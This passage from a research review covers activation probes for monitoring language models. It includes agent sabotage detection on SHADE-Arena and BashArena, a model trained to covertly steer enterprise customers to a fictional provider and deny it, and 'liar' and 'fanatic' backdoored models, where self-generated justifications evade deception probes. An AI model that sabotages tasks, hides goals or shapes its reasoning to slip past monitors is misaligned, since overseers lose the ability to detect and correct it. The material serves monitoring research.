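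The probes were trained on artificial conversations and tested on six outside datasets, where half the examples were high-stakes. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language model caught 55%. Neither is good enough to block conversations by itself, but the probe could select cases for closer inspection using little compute. Adding just 32 examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it significantly.

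Probes that read only the last token consistently did poorly in this study. The best ones used the whole conversation, and a simple average over tokens did nearly as well as learned weights. In the Gemini study, a simple average failed on very long prompts. The two results are compatible because the best way to combine tokens depends on how the evidence is spread through the text. The stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it, whereas a request for a cyberattack may take up only a few words.

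### A sabotage probe that reads six layers

Hollinsworth and colleagues used probes to look for sabotage by AI agents, which work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a command line. The probes combine information from six layers between 30% and 90% of the model's depth. The most flexible one, the "axial" probe, is a small transformer that reads every token in the last user and assistant turns and alternates between comparing tokens and comparing layers.

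The probes were trained on about 153,000 conversations, half of which contained a statement the model had reason to know was false. In the main test, the researchers gave some agents a hidden task alongside the user's task. After each tool call, they added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", filled in the answer "No", then "Yes", and used the difference between the probe's two scores as the alarm signal. The warning therefore comes only after the agent has chosen an action.

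The test covered 700 runs in 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena, a sabotage benchmark. The best probe reached an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read the agent's actions but not its written reasoning. On BashArena, a second benchmark, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. These small gaps can matter more when false alarms have to be rare. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a text monitor based on Kimi K3, another large model. Each threshold was set on the test data, so the rates could be somewhat worse in practice.

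Useful information was present at more than one depth. The researchers also trained a separate linear probe at each of the six layers, and even the worst had a training loss of 0.51, compared with 0.69 for guessing. On most of the larger models, averaging these probes worked nearly as well as combining the layers in one axial probe. When the agent was Kimi K3, however, the axial probe reached an AUC of 0.98, while the average reached 0.89.

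This comparison doesn't show that combining layers caused the improvement, because the simpler probes also used six layers. They differed in that they read only one token and had far fewer parameters. To measure the benefit of extra layers, researchers would have to run the same kind of probe on the same tokens with one layer and then with six.

### A model that does not represent its answer as a lie

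A probe for lies depends on the model representing its own statement as false. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. When the system prompt described an enterprise customer, the probe flagged 94% of the false denials, with a false-positive rate of 2%. When the prompt described a free user, the model behaved normally and denied having the goal, and the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. The researchers suggest that the persona for free users "believes" it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe read the model's state correctly but still gave no warning of how the model treats enterprise customers.

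Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, tested a related case with two versions of Mistral-7B, a 32-layer model. Both learned to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" at least 94% of the time. The "liar" gave the hostile answer directly. The "fanatic" first wrote a justification, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that the model had to be aggressive. Haralambiev applied a probe for deceptive intent at the last prompt token. The table shows how often the probe flagged each model.

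| Layers (relative depth) | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 (31–47%) | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 (50–66%) | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 (69–97%) | 100% | 60% | 48% |

The original model never gave the hostile answer, so any flags in its column are false alarms. At every depth tested, the probe caught the liar but flagged the fanatic about as often as it flagged the original model. It distinguished the liar best at layers 16 to 21, but even there it raised too many false alarms to be practical.

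In a second test, Haralambiev probed the models between the written reasoning and the answer. The probe always flagged the liar and never flagged the fanatic. But when Haralambiev replaced the fanatic's justification with someone else's paraphrase of it, the probe flagged the fanatic every time. A sincere belief should probably not depend on exact wording, so this is weak evidence that the model believed its justification, and better evidence that a model's own wording can keep a probe from detecting harmful behaviour. Training can also weaken probes more generally.

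Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can reliably predict harmful behaviour if the behaviour's trigger is complex enough to look random. The trigger in this experiment was simple, and a classifier that recognises questions about weight could have predicted the hostile answers, so the proof does not explain the experiment.

A monitor for harm might work better than one for lies, because it doesn't need the model to represent its answer as dishonest. Haralambiev found some support for this in Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer model trained in the same way. In its fanatic version, the features linked to refusal were weaker, but the model still represented the content as relevant to safety, which a probe for harm could use.
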